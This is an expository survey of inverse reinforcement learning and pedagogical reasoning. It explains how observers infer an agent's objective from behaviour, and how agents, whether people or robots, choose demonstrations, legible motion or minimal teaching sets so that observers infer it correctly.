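# How an agent can teach an observer its objective: pedagogical reasoning and inverse reinforcement learning

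## How an observer infers an objective from behaviour

People who ride in, work beside or supervise a machine need to anticipate what it will do, which is easier when they know roughly what its objective is. An objective, also called a reward function, is a rule that scores outcomes, and the machine acts to make the score as high as it can. Few people ever see that rule written down, so they have to infer it from the machine's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the formal study of this inference. IRL methods assume that the observed behaviour serves an objective well and infer which objective that could be. In pedagogical reasoning, an agent predicts how an observer will interpret its behaviour and chooses what to do or show so that the observer interprets it correctly.

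*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to change lanes quickly to make a right turn. The car suddenly brakes and merges behind another car, because speeding up to merge in front would be less safe. A passenger who knows that the car prioritises safety well above speed can anticipate the braking, but one who doesn't know this may be frightened by it. A passenger needs only a rough sense of the car's trade-offs to anticipate its behaviour, and doesn't have to be able to write them as an equation. However, not every drive reveals these trade-offs. On an empty highway, a cautious car and an aggressive car both stay in their lane at the speed limit, so a passenger could watch for hours without learning which of the two it was.

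Researchers developed most of the mathematics for the opposite case, in which a human demonstrates and a machine watches. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted machines to learn tasks such as driving, which a competent human can do but where an engineer would struggle to specify how to trade off the different aims. The teacher is the party that knows the objective, whether or not it means to teach, and the observer is the party that watches. Either can be a human or a machine. A demonstration is a course of behaviour in one situation.

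### The objective as a weighted sum

An observer needs a description of the situation to judge behaviour, and nearly everyone in this field uses a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and the optimal policy collects the most discounted reward over time.

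*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) uses a delivery robot that has to carry a package across a grid with patches of mud. The state is mainly the robot's position, and an action moves it to a neighbouring square. The reward function penalises every action, with an extra penalty for mud.

That reward function is linear, as most are in this literature:

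R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … , or w·φ for short.

Each φ is a feature, meaning a measurable fact about a step, such as whether the robot crossed mud or how close the next car was. Each w is the weight on that feature. Without discounting, the total reward for a route is the sum of each weight multiplied by its feature count. In Lee and colleagues' example, the robot's weights include −3 for mud and −1 for each action. A direct route that takes four actions and crosses mud once scores −4 − 3 = −7. A six-action route around the mud scores −6, so the robot goes around.

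A linear reward can still express complicated objectives, because a designer can make the features as complicated as the task demands. The assumption about what the observer knows is more restrictive. Huang and colleagues assume the person already knows which features matter, and Lee and colleagues assume the person knows the whole MDP except the weights. A passenger won't infer the weight on smooth turning without knowing that it affects the car's score.

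### Ruling candidates out

Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first machine-learning treatment of it. They began by characterising the set of all reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), restates their condition for an MDP with finitely many states. Label the action that the teacher takes in each state as action 1. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

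(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, and P₁ and Pₐ give the transition probabilities under the observed action and action a. The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state for an agent that keeps following the observed policy. The inequality compares taking the observed action now with taking action a now, assuming the agent follows the observed policy afterwards in both cases. If no such one-step change of action increases the long-run value from any state, the policy is optimal.

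An observer who performs exact inference keeps every candidate objective under which the observed behaviour would have been optimal and rejects the rest. Huang and colleagues write this as a likelihood that can only be 1 or 0, so an observer who starts with equal confidence in all candidates ends with equal confidence in those that remain. Many usually remain, including the useless objective that scores everything zero. Ng and Russell therefore added tie-breaking preferences, chiefly for a reward function that separates the observed policy from other policies by a wide margin, and used linear programming to find the preferred one.

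Exact inference is brittle. If a human driver misses a turn through inattention, the exact observer permanently rules out the driver's true objective. Two conflicting demonstrations may rule out every candidate except the trivial one.

### Weighing candidates

The usual repair is to assume that the teacher tends to choose good actions without always choosing the best. Write Q(s, a) for the long-run reward of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Under Boltzmann choice, or softmax, the probability that the teacher takes action a is

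P(a | s, R) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ),

where the sum runs over every action b open to the teacher. The number λ is the temperature. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper that dates from 2016, spell out its limits: as λ falls towards zero the teacher always takes the best action, and as λ grows without bound the teacher picks at random. In between, a small mistake is fairly likely and a costly one is rare.

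The observer then runs the rule backwards with Bayes' theorem:

P(R | behaviour) = P(behaviour | R) P(R) / Σ P(behaviour | R′) P(R′).

P(R) is the prior, the observer's confidence in a candidate before seeing any behaviour, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the candidates. The probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of the individual actions. The worse an action would be if a candidate were the true objective, the more it now counts against that candidate, but no candidate's probability drops to zero.

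Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced the Bayesian version in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that a typical IRL problem contains too little information to identify a single reward function, so the observer should hold a probability distribution over reward functions. They also showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm is the special case in which the teacher is optimal, the observer knows the entire policy, and the prior favours rewards close to zero. They tested the approach on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, using programs as both teacher and observer. The teachers were imperfect: some had stopped learning before they reached the optimal policy, and others did not plan quite far enough ahead. The Bayesian observer's estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of the older algorithm.

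*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies the exponential rule to whole routes instead of single actions, so the probability of a route is proportional to exp(w·φ), with φ summed along the route. The two rules give different probabilities when routes branch unevenly. Suppose three routes with equal reward lead from A to B, and two of them share their first step. The route-level rule gives each route a probability of one third. The action-level rule splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the route that branches off alone gets a half and the other two get a quarter each.

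The teachers were 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers doing their jobs, and the observer was a machine. It learned weights for road types, speeds, lanes and turns from over 100,000 miles of GPS traces, then predicted the routes of 7,403 unseen trips. On average, its predicted route shared 78.8% of the distance with the real one, compared with 77.3% for the action-level rule and 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest road. The difference between the two exponential rules is small but statistically significant. Both did much better than the fastest-road model, which suggests that learning the drivers' trade-offs matters more than the exact form of the choice rule. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a later, much larger system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended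 routes by 16 to 24%.

Rawat and Rust also point out that economists arrived at the same softmax formula independently. In their models, the person chooses perfectly well but uses facts the economist cannot see, so the choices only look random from outside. Huang and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the teacher is perfectly optimal but the observer cannot quite tell the best route from a nearly best one. Having the same formula in each case is mathematically convenient, but it leaves unclear what λ measures. It could reflect the teacher's mistakes, facts the observer lacks, or the observer's difficulty in telling similar routes apart. Researchers still use the formula by default. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts Boltzmann choice as the standard model of the demonstrator, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form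 Reward Centroids* (2025) treats it as one of three models in use, alongside perfect optimality and a rule related to Ziebart and colleagues'.

### People as observers

This account helps the passenger in the car only if people read behaviour in a similar way. Psychologists have found that they do so in a fairly similar way, at least in simple settings. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, modelled human goal inference with the same two ingredients, softmax choice in an MDP and Bayes' theorem. In their first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a small maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. The dot followed a path that the experimenters had drawn, and it was not meant to be teaching anyone.

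Viewers watched a dot move through a maze and rated how likely it was to be heading for A or B. A wall stood in the maze, and in some versions it had a gap. When the wall was solid and the dot went around it, viewers rated A and B about equally likely, because the shortest path to either went that way. When the wall had a gap and the dot still went around, they rated B less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The viewers inferred the dot's goal by comparing its route with one it could have taken, and IRL depends on the same kind of comparison.

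The best of the models, which allowed the dot's goal to change now and then, correlated at 0.97 with the viewers' average ratings. A crude heuristic, which takes the goal to be whatever the dot last moved towards, reached 0.96. The two make nearly the same prediction on most trials, so the overall correlation can hardly separate them. A smaller set of trials provides better evidence. In these, the latest moves were ambiguous between A and B, and only the earlier path favoured one of them. When the dot had gone around the gap, viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as the planning models predicted, whereas the heuristic predicted roughly equal ratings. The simplest planning model, with one fixed goal, did worst overall at 0.82. So people seem to weigh a whole path against the alternatives, but how well a model describes them depends heavily on its assumptions about what they think a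 goal is. Guessing which of three letters a dot is heading for is also easier than estimating the relative weight of safety and speed in a car's objective.

### One detour around the mud

The delivery robot illustrates that harder job. Let c be the extra penalty for crossing a patch of mud, measured in actions. Its true value is 3, from the weights of −3 and −1. For simplicity, suppose the observer considers only c = 1, c = 3 and c = 5, and starts with a probability of one third on each. In demonstration A, the robot reaches a patch of mud and goes around it, which takes two extra actions.

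The exact observer rules out c = 1, because the detour is optimal only if the penalty for mud is at least two actions. It assigns probability one half to each of the other two candidates, which fit the detour equally well.

The Boltzmann observer compares the two routes under each candidate. The detour costs 2 and the crossing costs c, so the detour is better by c − 2. With only two routes to choose between and a temperature of 1, the softmax rule reduces to

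P(detour | c) = exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−c)) = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − c)).

This gives 0.269 for c = 1, 0.731 for c = 3 and 0.953 for c = 5. The priors are equal and cancel, so the observer divides each number by the sum of all three, 1.953.

| | c = 1 | c = 3 (true) | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demonstration | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Advantage of the detour, in actions | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Probability of the detour | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
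| Exact observer after A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Boltzmann observer after A | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The observer has correctly learned that c is probably not 1. But most of the probability that left c = 1 went to c = 5, and the correct candidate barely gained, so the observer has overshot. This happens because, under the choice rule, a robot that strongly prefers the detour would almost never cross the mud, while one that mildly prefers it would sometimes cross. A detour is therefore always somewhat better evidence for the more extreme candidate. No temperature makes the true value the most probable. At λ = 0.5 the three probabilities are 0.06, 0.44 and 0.50, and at λ = 5 they are 0.27, 0.33 and 0.39.

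If the robot meets a second, identical patch and takes the same detour, the observer multiplies by the same likelihoods again and gets probabilities of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60. The second detour reverses part of the true candidate's earlier gain in probability, even though the robot acted optimally both times.

Whether the overshoot causes a wrong prediction depends on how the observer uses the belief. Suppose avoiding the next patch of mud would take a four-action detour. The robot will drive through, since its true c is 3, which is less than 4. An observer who uses only the most probable candidate, c = 5, expects it to go around. Ramachandran and Amir proved that an observer who must act on an uncertain belief does best on average by planning for the mean reward. After demonstration A, the mean of c is about 3.7, slightly below 4, so planning for the mean gives the right prediction. The exact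 observer's mean is 4, which favours neither route.

### Running the inference on the observer's behalf

So far the teacher has only done its task, without trying to help the observer infer its objective. But the robot knows its own weights and can do the arithmetic above itself. Given a model of how the person updates, it can compute in advance that a detour will lead them to assign a probability of 0.37 to the true weights and 0.49 to an exaggerated version, and it can compare that result with what any other demonstration would achieve. Huang and colleagues built their method on this swap of roles, with the machine as teacher and the human as observer. The machine searches for the situations in which its own optimal behaviour would most increase the probability the person assigns to the true weights. They tested the method with human participants and a simulated car.

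The method works only as well as its model of the human learner. Research on robot teaching still tends to base that model on IRL. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) keeps the assumption from earlier work that a human learner infers the reward weights from demonstrations, then plans with them to predict what the robot will do. If that assumption is roughly right, the delivery robot can predict that a second two-action detour would teach the person little. It would teach more by finding a patch of mud that it would drive straight through and letting the person watch it do so.

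## Showing a task versus doing it

In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho and colleagues distinguish doing a task from showing it. Someone doing a task chooses actions only for their reward, while someone showing it also considers what an observer will conclude. In their example, a cook making dinner washes their hands after touching raw chicken and carries on. If a complete beginner is watching, the cook may wash for longer and in plain view, so that the beginner sees how important it is to keep raw meat away from other food.

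Showing is a kind of pedagogical action, meaning behaviour the teacher chooses at least partly for the belief it will produce in an observer. A rough test is whether the teacher would have behaved differently with nobody watching. IRL algorithms normally assume that the teacher is only doing the task. That assumption was true of the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, but it poorly describes a parent who ties a child's shoelaces slowly and pauses at the loop.

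### Choosing examples for a learner

The mathematics of showing comes from research on how people teach concepts by example. Suppose a teacher wants to convey the concept "even numbers" with three examples, and may repeat a number. Someone drawing at random from a finite list of even numbers is just as likely to draw 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. Both sets fit the concept, but a learner who sees 2, 2, 2 will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2". Ho and colleagues, who give this example, conclude that good teaching examples must both fit the concept and distinguish it from others the learner might have in mind.

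Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, gave this idea a precise form with two equations. Let h be a concept and d a set of examples. Then

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) P(h).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that would make the learner confident in the right concept, and the exponent α sets how strong that preference is. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among the true examples, and as α grows the teacher concentrates on the set that works best. The second equation is Bayes' theorem for a learner who knows that a helpful teacher picked the examples.

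Each equation depends on the other's solution. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks at random, work out what a learner would infer, work out what a teacher would pick for that learner, and repeat until nothing changes. The equations can have several solutions, and the starting teacher determines which one the procedure reaches.

Shafto and colleagues tested the equations on people. In one experiment, 18 students each saw a series of rectangles on a board and, for each one, clicked two points to help another person locate it. The computer marked each point as inside or outside the rectangle. After adjusting for the areas of the regions, the researchers found that 87% of the inside points were in the rectangle's corners and 97% of the outside points were close to its edge. Random clicking would have given about 50% and 33%.

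In another experiment, 28 people looked at 27 lines, most of medium length, and picked three to teach someone the distribution of lengths. Nearly half picked one short, one medium and one long line, whereas a random draw would most often produce three medium ones. Teaching examples can therefore be more useful than random ones even when they are less typical.

This also means that a learner needs to know how the examples were chosen. Another 84 people saw three of the lines and rated how likely other lengths were to belong to the category. Some saw lines that a teacher had picked, and others saw random draws. The researchers told half of each group the truth about where the lines came from and told the other half the opposite. People who believed a teacher had picked the lines extended the category less widely, because they took the longest and shortest examples to mark its limits. Of the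 four groups, those who saw random lines but believed a teacher had picked them extended it least.

### Doing, observing and showing

Ho and colleagues carried the teacher's equation over to demonstrations. The concept becomes an objective R, and the set of examples becomes a demonstration j. They also simplified the learner. Theirs is a literal observer, who assumes the teacher is simply doing the task, so there is no loop to solve. The model has three layers:

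1. P_doing(j | R) is the probability that someone with objective R who is only doing the task would produce demonstration j. It comes from the softmax rule.
2. P_observing(R | j) is the literal observer's belief in R after seeing j. It comes from applying Bayes' theorem to P_doing.
3. P_showing(j | R) is the probability that a teacher with objective R picks j in order to teach:

P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ P_observing(R | j′)^α,

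where the sum runs over every demonstration j′ that the teacher could give.

A proof in the paper's appendix shows that a teacher can have reason to prefer one route over another even when both are equally short and end at the goal. For example, suppose a teacher starts in the middle of the bottom row of a grid three squares wide and two high. Goal X is in the top left corner and goal Y is in the top right. Two routes to X are shortest. The outer route goes left and then up, and the inner route goes up and then left. Someone who is only doing the task has no reason to prefer either.

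An observer can still learn more from the outer route. Going up is also a sensible first step towards Y, so a person heading for Y would need to make only one mistake to take the inner route to X, but two to take the outer route. The proof works for any probabilities with this pattern. For example, suppose a teacher whose goal is X takes each route to X with probability 0.45, and a teacher whose goal is Y takes the outer route to X with probability 0.02 and the inner one with probability 0.08. The routes to Y mirror these. An observer who starts with equal confidence in X and Y assigns X a probability of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.02) = 0.96 after seeing the outer route, and 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.08) = 0.85 after seeing the inner one.

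| Route | Doing, if the goal is X | Doing, if the goal is Y | Observer's belief in X | Showing X, α = 1 | Showing X, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer route to X | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Inner route to X | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Inner route to Y | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Outer route to Y | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The last two columns come from raising the observer's beliefs to the power α and rescaling them to add up to 1. At α = 10, the beliefs of 0.96 and 0.85 become about 0.65 and 0.19 before rescaling, so the teacher takes the outer route about 77% of the time. At α = 1, the teacher prefers the outer route only slightly and still goes to the wrong goal about a tenth of the time.

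### How people show a task

Ho and colleagues then tested whether people show tasks in this way. In both experiments, they recruited people online, and those asked to teach believed that another person would watch them.

The first experiment used a grid with three possible goals, and the researchers analysed data from 59 of the 60 participants. They told everyone where the reward was. They paid the Do group for reaching it, and the Show group according to how well a partner, who would see only their moves, did on the task. For two of the goals, one approach was less ambiguous than the other, as in the small grid above. The Show group used the less ambiguous approach an average of 1.82 out of three times per goal, compared with 1.05 for the Do group.

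The Show and Do groups differed on the third goal, although the model predicted they would not. People in the Show group changed direction more than once on an average of 0.83 trials, against 0.26 in the Do group. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have swerved to make it clearer to the observer that they meant to go straight to that goal. The model does not account for this, so it seems to leave out some of the ways people show their goal.

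The second experiment is closer to teaching an objective, because what the observer learned would apply to other grids. Participants crossed a grid to reach a yellow tile worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe, meaning they didn't change the score. Orange, purple and cyan could each be safe or dangerous, which makes eight possible objectives. Participants lost 2 points for stepping on a dangerous tile. The researchers told all participants which colours were safe. They also told the Show group that another person would watch their moves and then cross a different grid, and that the points this person won would count towards the bonus of the participant they had watched.

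Suppose all three colours are safe. An efficient path that happens to cross only an orange tile is good evidence that orange is safe, but it leaves purple and cyan open, and so four of the eight objectives. A teacher who wanders over all three colours settles the matter. Based on the 58 people they could analyse, the researchers found that the Show group did wander in this way:

| Average per person | Do | Show |
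|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of coloured tiles after the first one | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Revisits to a tile already crossed | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Entropy is higher when a person spreads their visits more evenly over the colours. The most striking difference is that people who were only doing the task almost never revisited a tile, while people who were showing it often stepped back and forth where two safe colours met. The model had predicted this looping, because each step onto a safe colour when a white tile was available is further evidence that the colour is safe.

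Wandering could also be a sign of carelessness, which a softmax model of doing can reproduce with a higher temperature. The researchers fitted that model to the Show group's paths with the temperature free to rise, but the showing model still described them better. The ordinary doing model fit the Do group's paths better.

They then gave the paths to maximum-likelihood IRL, a standard algorithm that looks for the single set of weights under which the observed behaviour is most probable. The algorithm assumes the teacher is doing the task, and it searches over continuous weights, whereas the showing model includes only the eight objectives. Even so, the weights it learned from the Show group's paths were closer to the true ones than those it learned from the Do group's. People who train machines by demonstration may therefore get better results by asking the demonstrator to show the task.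 This result is only indirect evidence about machines that teach people.

### What showing costs

The two groups won about the same number of points (p = 0.80), so the researchers found no evidence that the loops and detours lowered the Show group's score. But the experiment was a poor test of that effect, because an extra step onto a safe tile carried no penalty.

The equation for showing also has no penalty for long demonstrations. P_showing depends only on what the observer would believe, so a teacher with a large α would take a very long detour to make the observer slightly more confident. Ho and colleagues kept the model's demonstrations reasonable by limiting their length and excluding any that a person doing the task would almost never produce.

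Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, built the price into the plan itself. Their teacher plans a sequence of actions in which each step is worth

task reward + β × (b′ − b),

where b is the probability that the observer assigns to the truth before the step and b′ is the probability after it. The teacher must therefore keep track of the observer's beliefs as well as its own position. The weight β is an exchange rate between points and belief. At β = 0 the teacher is just doing the task. For any higher β the teacher is willing to give up some reward to inform the observer, which makes the definition of pedagogical action exact.

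In the two-goal grid, the outer route raises the observer's belief in X from 0.50 to 0.96 and the inner route raises it to 0.85, a difference of 0.11. If the outer route earned one point less than the inner one, and the observer's beliefs stayed the same, the teacher would take it only if β were above about 9.

The researchers fitted this planner to each person in the tile experiment. The average β was 5.31 for the Show group and 2.55 for the Do group. Read literally, and ignoring discounting, a β of 5.31 means that someone would give up about 4.6 points, slightly more than the penalty for two dangerous tiles, to raise an observer's belief in the true objective from one in eight to certainty. These averages are rough because the estimates varied a great deal from person to person. Adding the observer's beliefs to the planner improved its fit overwhelmingly for the Show group but not significantly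 for the Do group, so the Do group's average β does not show that its members were teaching.

In a further experiment, 80 people acted as teachers, conveying a fact about how the world works rather than an objective. The fact was whether green tiles were "strong" or "weak". Strong tiles made the player jump over the next tile three times in four, and weak tiles did so one time in four. Players lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile. People in the Show group had a reason to accept these losses, because they gained or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner could tell which kind the green tiles were.

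The Show group jumped more often than the Do group, and the odds that a given jump risked landing on red were about 2.7 times as high. Jumping over a red tile from a strong green one carries a one-in-four chance of landing on it, for an expected loss of 2.5 points. This risk makes sense only if the observer thinks about intentions. Few people would try to clear a red tile from a weak green one, so someone who tries probably knows that the green tile is strong. An observer who only counted how often jumps succeeded would learn just as much from a jump over a harmless tile. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, teachers planning for an observer who only counts outcomes jumped more than usual but took no extra risks. Teachers planning for an observer who infers intentions did take extra risks, as people did.

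The teachers' efforts also helped human observers. Among 320 people who later watched the jumping demonstrations, those who saw the Show group had 2.3 times the odds of correctly judging whether the tiles were strong or weak. When the researchers reused the tile-colour demonstrations to test observers, the odds ratio was 1.5.

### Legible motion

Robotics researchers had already studied a narrower version of showing, in which the robot is the teacher and a person is the observer. For example, when a robot arm reaches for one of two cups standing side by side, a person working next to it wants to know early which one is the target.

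Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that earlier work had often conflated. Motion is predictable if a person who knows the goal would expect that path, and legible if a person who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the path. When a robot reaches for one of two cups, a direct reach is more predictable, but a reach that swings out, away from the wrong cup, is more legible, although it is longer and somewhat odd to watch. Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict in practice.

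The observer has to judge from an unfinished movement, so models of legibility compare what the robot has done so far with what it would have done for each goal. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) divides the minimum cost of reaching a goal by the minimum cost of reaching it with a plan that includes the steps already taken. Suppose the minimum cost for goal A is 10 and the robot's first steps are part of that plan, so the ratio is 1. Goal B would have cost 8 from the start but costs 12 with those steps included, so its ratio is 0.67. The observer favours A because the first steps would have been wasteful for B. A softmax rule converts the ratios into probabilities. With a temperature of 0.1 and equal priors, A gets a probability of 0.97.

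More legible plans were also generally less efficient in Persiani and Hellström's tests on standard planning problems. Some problems left little room to improve legibility, and the method needed an extra term to stop it from sacrificing too much efficiency. Exaggerating a robot's motion helps observers only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a robot's path could stray from what an observer would expect, and tested paths on both sides of the limit with people new to robots. Exaggeration within the limit made the goal significantly easier to identify, but when paths went beyond it, people found the motion confusing and became less confident that they knew what the robot was doing.

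*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) extends legibility to whole policies in an MDP by rewarding the agent for actions that make its goal easy to infer. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) deals with several observers at once and includes paths that head for a decoy before turning to the real goal.

Legible motion is pedagogical action as defined above, but it conveys much less than an objective. The observer infers which of a few possible goals the agent is moving toward, and knowing that goal is useful only until the movement ends. Ho and colleagues' first experiment was of this kind. In their second, the observer learned which colours were dangerous and could use that knowledge on a new grid. In the later paper, they point out that showing is worthwhile only when the learner can use the lesson in new situations, since otherwise the teacher could do the task and let the learner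 copy it.

Exaggeration is also riskier when teaching a set of weights than when teaching a goal. A robot arm that swings far to the left still conveys "the left cup", because there is nothing further left to confuse it with. The delivery robot from the previous section can mislead its observer by exaggerating. Its true penalty for mud is 3 actions, and the observer initially considers penalties of 1, 3 and 5 equally likely. Suppose the robot makes a four-action detour around a patch of mud to emphasise its dislike of mud. The Boltzmann observer, again at a temperature of 1, now assigns the three penalties probabilities of 0.05, 0.26 and 0.70, so the true value is less likely than it was before the demonstration. An exact observer rules out the true value altogether, since a robot with a penalty of 3 would have crossed the mud. If the robot had driven through, the Boltzmann observer would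 have given the true value a probability of 0.37.

A robot that predicted what the observer would infer would therefore cross the mud, which also earns it more reward, so here showing and doing agree. Huang and colleagues' simulated car relies on the same agreement. It chooses only which situations to show and drives optimally in each, so it gives up no reward within any of them, and even an exact observer will never rule out its true objective.

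## Finding the smallest set of demonstrations that fixes an objective

Teaching an objective usually takes several demonstrations, and how much each one adds depends on the others. Algorithmic teaching, also called machine teaching, studies how to compute the best set of examples for a learner (the observer) whose learning rule the teacher knows. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) describes it as the inverse of machine learning. A teaching algorithm starts with the model the teacher wants and looks for the best training set for getting a learning algorithm to produce it. In nearly all the work below, both the teacher and the learner are computer programs.

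Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, uses a simple case to show how a teacher can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. The learner has to find the threshold on a line where the labels change from negative to positive. If it sees n random examples, its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. If it chooses which points to ask about, it can halve the remaining interval each time, so its error shrinks like 1/2ⁿ. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two examples, one just to each side of it.

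### Counting the examples

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, proposed a measure of how hard something is to teach. Suppose the learner starts with a set H of candidates. A teaching set for a candidate h is a set of examples that fits h and no other candidate in H. The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever candidate needs the most examples:

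TD(H) = max over h in H of (min |T|), where T is a teaching set for h.

The measure would be trivial if the teacher and learner could agree on a code, such as one in which the choice of first example identifies the target. Goldman and Kearns prevent this by requiring the examples to teach the target to every learner that picks a candidate consistent with them.

A simple objective can take many demonstrations to teach. In a case modelled on one of theirs, a robot avoids either one of 20 floor materials or none, and each demonstration shows how it treats one material. If the robot avoids gravel, a single demonstration on gravel is enough. If it avoids nothing, the teacher has to show it crossing all 20, because the observer can't rule out that the robot avoids a material it hasn't been shown crossing.

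Goldman and Kearns also proved that finding the smallest teaching set is equivalent to set cover. Set cover is the problem of choosing, from a collection of sets, the fewest that together include every object on a list. In teaching, the objects are the wrong candidates, and each example corresponds to the set of candidates it rules out. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

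The delivery robot, with its true mud penalty of c = 3 and the same three candidates as before, provides a very small case. Demonstration A is the two-action detour from earlier. In demonstration B the robot drives through a patch of mud that it could have avoided with a four-action detour. In demonstration C there is no mud in the way, and the robot drives straight to its destination. An exact observer draws these conclusions:

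| Demonstration | c = 1 | c = 3 (true) | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: takes a two-action detour | Ruled out | Kept | Kept |
| B: crosses mud to save four actions | Kept | Kept | Ruled out |
| C: no mud in the way | Kept | Kept | Kept |

A and B together leave only c = 3. Neither is enough alone, and C adds nothing. One demonstration would be enough for either of the other penalties. If c were 1, the robot would cross the mud to save two actions, which would rule out 3 and 5. If c were 5, it would take the four-action detour, which would rule out 1 and 3. The teaching dimension of the three candidates is therefore 2, because c = 3 needs one demonstration to rule out 1 and another to rule out 5.

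### Half-spaces of weights

An observer who considers every possible set of weights has infinitely many candidates, so the teacher can't list the wrong ones. It can still describe what each demonstration rules out. Let μ(s, a) be the discounted feature counts that the teacher can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the long-run reward is Q(s, a) = w·μ(s, a). An exact observer who sees the teacher take action a concludes that it was at least as good as every alternative b:

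w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

The weights that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The weights that satisfy the inequalities for every state, optimal action and alternative action form the behavioural equivalence class, the set of all objectives under which the teacher's whole policy is optimal. These inequalities restate Ng and Russell's condition in terms of feature counts.

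For the delivery robot, the weights are w_mud and w_action. The detour in A has one mud crossing fewer than the direct route and two actions more. B reverses the comparison, with one crossing more and four actions fewer. In C, any alternative would have taken some number k of extra actions. The constraints are

A: −w_mud + 2w_action ≥ 0

B: w_mud − 4w_action ≥ 0

C: −k·w_action ≥ 0.

Setting w_action to −1 and w_mud to −c turns A into c ≥ 2 and B into c ≤ 4. C implies only that actions don't earn reward. Adding the inequalities for A and B gives −2w_action ≥ 0, which implies the same thing, so C is redundant even for an observer who doesn't already know that actions are costly.

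This observer still can't tell c = 3 from c = 2.5, but that makes no difference if the robot only meets single patches of mud. A detour on a grid always adds an even number of actions, so every penalty strictly between 2 and 4 leads to the same choices. More varied obstacles would narrow this range.

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work through a similar case with discounting. In their six-square grid, one corner is the destination, and a grey square lies on the short route to it from the far corner. With γ = 0.9, the optimal policy takes the long route if the penalty for the grey square is at least 1 + 0.9² + 0.9³ = 2.539 times the penalty for a white one. A single demonstration from the far corner gives the learner the whole equivalence class. An optimal demonstration from a different square shows only that neither colour earns reward and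 that grey is no better than white.

Because many objectives produce the same behaviour, Brown and Niekum don't require the learner to find the true weights w\*. They adapt the general teaching problem from Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, and ask for the smallest set of demonstrations D such that

w\*·(μ\* − μ̂) ≤ ε, where ŵ = IRL(D).

Here μ\* denotes the feature counts of the teacher's policy, and μ̂ denotes those of the policy optimal under the learned weights ŵ. The left-hand side is the reward the learner loses, under the true objective, by acting on what it inferred. Brown and Niekum call this policy loss, and a more general name is regret.

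### Shrinking the volume

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) gave an earlier teaching algorithm for IRL learners that used the same half-spaces. The algorithm measures the learner's uncertainty by the volume of weights that remain. It estimates this volume by drawing thousands of weight vectors at random from a box and calculating the share that satisfy every constraint so far. It then finds the start state from which the teacher's optimal behaviour would eliminate the most volume, adds that demonstration, and repeats until the remaining volume is small enough.

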